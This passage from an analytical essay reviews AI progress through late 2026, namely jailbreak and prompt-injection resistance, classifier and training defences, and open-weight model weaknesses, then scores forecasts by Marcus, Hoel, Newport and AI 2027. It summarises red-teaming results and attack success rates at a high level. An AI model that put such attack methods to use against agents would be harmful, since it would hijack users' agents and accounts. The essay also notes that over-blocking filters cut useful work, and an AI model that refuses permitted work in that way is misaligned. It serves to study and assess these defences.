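If the gains came only from filters around the models, they would be good news for customers but little evidence that the models themselves had improved. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, makes a similar distinction. Developers can change the model, by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or by post-training, or they can safeguard its deployment, by monitoring inputs and outputs and controlling who has access.

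Filters account for part of the improvement. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' prompts and the model's answers for forbidden content. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a November 2026 article for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks on the model alone succeeded 3.70% of the time. With extra safeguards that inspect what the model reads and review risky actions before they happen, no attack succeeded in 129 situations, though with that sample size the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as about 2%.

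OpenAI's sixfold improvement, by contrast, came from putting GPT-Red's attacks into training, so the model itself improved. The university researchers with the two attack tools got a similar result on a smaller scale with a system called PIPETTE. It rewards an attacking program for finding new kinds of attack, then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked on less than 0.5% of attempts, though attackers who kept revising for around 250 tries still broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. Help Net Security points out that the training didn't make the agent overly cautious. One model finished 61.86% of its ordinary tasks before the training and 64.95% afterwards.

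A filter can reduce an agent's useful work by more than that. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags, along with whatever the agent needed from it. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. An agent that refused to read anything would be perfectly secure, so a robustness claim means little without a figure for how much useful work the agent still does.

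The leading companies use both methods. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse, a separate system screens its answers as it writes them, a stronger model may review high-risk requests, and OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across accounts, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI explains, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*, that "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse." FAR.AI tested models with their safeguards in place, so its results can't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance comes from the model itself.

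### Why open-weight models lag

Nvidia and Moonshot AI had the two worst results in Gray Swan's injection test. Both companies release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

One reason is that some developers leave safety to whoever uses the model. Cisco tested eight open-weight models in 2025 and found that single-message attacks succeeded a little over 10% of the time on average, while attacks over longer conversations succeeded more than 60% of the time. Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that users are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Another model has no moderation mechanism, according to its documentation. The gap between the two success rates tended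 to be smaller for models whose developers had put more work into safety.

The other reason is that a company running its own model can add filters, close accounts and correct a weakness overnight, but a developer can do none of this once people have downloaded its model. Whoever runs the copy chooses the safeguards, which doesn't help if that person wants to misuse it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a business hosting such a model itself wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". That business can at least add its own protection against prompt injection, because it wants the agent to resist.

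Keeping a model closed isn't enough to make it hard to trick. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models, for less than $300 each.

### Whether more capable models are harder to trick

Models' resistance to manipulation did not rise with ability in 2025, despite OpenAI's hope that a very intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed that year's contest and found that nearly all the agents were vulnerable, whatever their size or capability. More reasoning didn't help OpenAI's o3-mini, which attackers broke on 4.23% of attempts at the ordinary setting and 4.74% at the setting that makes it think longest.

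The 2026 results are mixed. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of Cisco's conversations against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra was somewhat harder to jailbreak than the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. But GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's mid-range models, resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's November contest. Gemini 4 Neon came out a day after the two GPT-6.2 models, and biological jailbreaks worked on it about twice as often as on either of them.

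A model can resist one kind of attack well and another poorly. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet when prompt injections were tried against the model in series of 15, 20% of the series succeeded, ten times the rate for Claude Opus 5. If resistance simply followed from intelligence, GPT-5.6 Sol should have done well on both tests. Among recent models at least, the developer's training goals and effort seem to matter more than general ability.

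### Which failures matter most

A success rate counts every break equally, whether the model has written something rude or helped someone into a hospital's computers. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a first method for ranking jailbreaks of models' cybersecurity safeguards by severity. Kumari lists its four factors:

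- capability gain, or what the jailbreak lets the model do that it otherwise wouldn't,
- capability scope, or how broad and powerful that ability is,
- ease of deployment, or how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice,
- ease of discovery, or how easily others could find and reproduce it.

With such a scale, a company could have a higher break rate than its rival and still be rated safer, if its breaks were hard to reproduce and unlocked little. A rare jailbreak that gives a beginner a working attack would count for more than thousands of trivial ones. The scale covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum's members will often be judging failures in their own products. The Forum calls the scale version 1.0 and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. It will be most useful if outside testers such as Gray Swan and FAR.AI adopt it too, because a company's severity scores for its own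 model are no easier to check than the success rates it reports.

### The manipulation claim in late 2026

The critics' fourth claim, that nobody has solved manipulation, is still true. No model has got through a large contest unbroken, and OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a problem. But the leading models have become harder to manipulate. Fewer than half as many series of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, and the same cheap search found hundreds of reusable jailbreaks in two models but none in two others. For the weakest models, many of them open-weight, it is still fair to say that nothing has improved.

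Falling attack success rates don't necessarily make users safer, because attackers may also have more agents to target. Suppose an attack works on 0.2% of the agents that read it. An attacker who emails it to 1,000 agents can expect to hijack about two. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.02%, but ten times as many people give an agent access to their inbox, the attacker can email 10,000 agents and still expect to hijack about two.

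## How forecasts based on a plateau have fared

Several critics made forecasts, and enough time has passed to check many of them. A forecast can fairly be called borne out if what it described has happened, and failed if events have clearly gone the other way. A forecast about a future date is still open, and one that no result could contradict is too vague to score. Most of the critics hedged with "may" or "perhaps". They deserve less blame for a hedged miss, but it still counts as a miss, because otherwise no hedged forecast could be wrong.

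| Forecast | Date | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: the doubling of ability has perhaps ended | April 2024 | Failed |
| Marcus: hallucinations and "stupid errors" may linger | April 2024 | Borne out |
| Marcus: a market correction may follow | April 2024 | Too vague |
| Hoel: longer thinking will matter far less than people expect | November 2024 | Mostly failed |
| Hoel: OpenAI may never release a GPT-5 | November 2024 | Failed |
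| Hoel: timelines have moved back | November 2024 | Open |
| A sceptic: no AGI on 1 January 2030, and none imminent | April 2025 | Open |
| Newport: AI may be about as good as it will get "for a while" | August 2025 | Failed |

### Marcus in April 2024

Marcus's claim that any doubling had "perhaps" come to an end was accurate about the previous year, when the best score on Epoch's index had hardly moved, but it failed as a forecast. A reader asked in the comments what a "doubling of capabilities" would mean. The question is fair, because a test score above 50% can't double and Epoch's index has no natural zero. Time horizons can double because they are measured in minutes. They doubled between seven and eight times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than three years later.

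The errors have lingered, as the letter-counting and car wash mistakes show. Marcus's conclusion that language models "may never be ready for prime time" if the errors lingered has held up less well. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so customers evidently pay for products that they know make mistakes. Marcus may still be right if "prime time" means work that nobody checks.

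He also said that OpenAI's $86 billion valuation could, in the most extreme case, come to look like a "WeWork moment", after the office-rental company whose value collapsed in 2019. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion by October 2025. In November 2026 the stock market did fall, so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. But Marcus can't get much credit for his warning, because he gave no date or size and any later fall in prices would have fit it.

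### Hoel and Newport

Hoel predicted in The Intrinsic Perspective that letting models think longer would not keep improvements coming at "anywhere near the previous rate". By the figures Lovely used, the time horizon doubled about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about every six months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reasoning models produced most of the second gain, and their successors improved faster still.

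Hoel's other phrase, "far less than people expect", is harder to assess because people expected different things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%, so progress on that test was slower than they expected, but far from the stall Hoel had in mind.

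His guess about GPT-5 was wrong about the name, since OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 followed six months later. His underlying suspicion has held up better. The AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by further training the same base model, though the company hasn't confirmed this. If that is right, GPT-5 was not the much larger pre-trained model many people had expected.

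Hoel also wrote that "timelines", the time until AI reaches or passes human ability, had lengthened, barring fundamental breakthroughs. Nobody can check this until such AI arrives. Some forecasters agreed with him for about a year, and the AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened over 2025 before shortening. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

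Two weeks after GPT-5's release, Newport asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". AI's abilities kept improving, with the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rising from 16% to 92.5% in the following year and GPT-6 Astra scoring 16 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. But Newport was mainly disputing claims by executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Newport thought that incremental gains couldn't take AI that far. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so that disagreement isn't settled yet.

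### AI 2027 by the same rule

The best-known forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Its overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

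In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, roughly a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. (OpenAI's later audit suggests that even a flawless programmer might not have reached 85%.) Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. OpenAI's reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.

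Averaged by category, progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors used the lower figure. They were less strict about time horizons, which grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of their forecast but 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally shared, which they say contained an error. Readers who relied on that graph would reasonably use the lower score.

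Lifland and Kokotajlo have since added a note raising the grade to "more like 75%" as of July 2026, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also acknowledged misses. China doesn't seem to have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario said it would, and their survey measure of how prominent AI is in the public's mind hadn't moved.

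The scenario forecast that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion. But the forecasting model behind the scenario also implied an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by then. Claude Mythos Preview's was about three hours in March. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in nine months, so that forecast will almost certainly fail, though METR has no tasks long enough to confirm this.

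### The forecasts of November 2026

By late 2026, forecasters were underestimating AI progress more often than overestimating it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found that coding benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

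METR thought that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which makes the AI-driven pace about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year.

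The evidence for this is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figures also include unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats from METR. The index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth may have been unusually slow in 2023–2025, which would make the later rate look faster.

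Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that small changes in how fast exponential progress accelerates can greatly change the predicted dates. In 2025, for example, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to much earlier ones.

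### Forecasts of a slowdown that are still open

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. That would be a plateau only in the mildest sense. Epoch's index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year, offers a reasonable test. A gain of seven points in 2027 would support Ord's forecast, but another 14 would not. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge Ord's forecast.

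The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much slower forecast than the AI Futures Project. In a survey from April and May, its median expert put AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel's median answer gave an 80% chance. Someone who gave both the 2050 date and the 80% chance would think AGI by 2050 40% likely (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later. AI could still improve every year until then, so this isn't a forecast of a plateau.

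### Better models and wider use

Forecasts of what AI can do often get mixed up with forecasts of what people will let it do. Persistent errors matter more for the second. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an AI's attempt takes ten minutes, and the person redoes any failed attempt. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is

10 + 60(1 − *p*)

minutes. That is 40 minutes at a 50% success rate and 22 minutes at 80%, so even an unreliable model saves time. But if checking takes as long as doing the task, the model saves time only if the person skips the check. If an unnoticed mistake costs 100 hours to put right, skipping the check pays only when the model fails less than 1% of the time.

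Programmers can catch errors in AI-written code by running tests, and they have adopted AI quickly. This helps explain how Marcus could be right about the errors and wrong about the market. METR found that even at Anthropic, research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

Manipulation also limits deployment, because the dependable protection against it is to restrict what an agent can read and do. A company might not let an agent both read its email and make payments, even if the agent is better at bookkeeping than the staff. Amodei's forecast about jobs could fail for this reason even if his forecasts about ability come true.

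Deployment doesn't always lag, though. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated the SWE-bench score but predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* forecast AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, but no delay in adoption. Sequoia invests in companies that sell AI products, so it has an interest in the adoption forecast.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the view that AI will spread over decades, like a "normal technology". It compares AlphaZero, which learned board games quickly by playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which need field trials at every stage. An email agent is closer to the car, because attackers don't try hard until it has access to real accounts. AI research is somewhere in between, since many experiments run entirely on computers but a company still has to trust the results. The AI Futures Project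 reports that one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thinks unreliable judgement and poor alignment (a failure to do what developers intend) could become the bottleneck even for automating programming. In that case, the errors critics complain about would also slow progress in AI's abilities.

### What counts as AGI

Whether the forecast for 1 January 2030 proves right depends heavily on how AGI is defined. The sceptic who made it in April 2025 cited the latest models' scores of under 5% on ARC-AGI-2. They said that a high score within a few years would show some progress towards AGI, but that even 100% would not show AGI itself. The best score passed 90% about 15 months later, which removed one piece of their evidence for slow progress, but the forecast still stands.

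Whether the forecast succeeds will depend on who judges it. The *Nature* essay that Marcus and his colleagues disputed claimed that AGI had arrived by February 2026, and by that account the forecast has already failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of its panel must agree that this has happened. Under that definition, AI's falling short in a single occupation could keep AGI from arriving, even after AI had transformed all the others. The sceptic also predicted that AGI wouldn't be "imminent" in 2030, which is even harder to judge.

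Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is about as demanding as the Institute's AGI, and arguably more so, yet they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assume no deliberate slowdown, and they had seen METR's report, while the Institute's panel answered six months before it came out. But those differences seem too small to account for a gap of more than 20 years, so the two groups probably disagree about how fast AI will improve.
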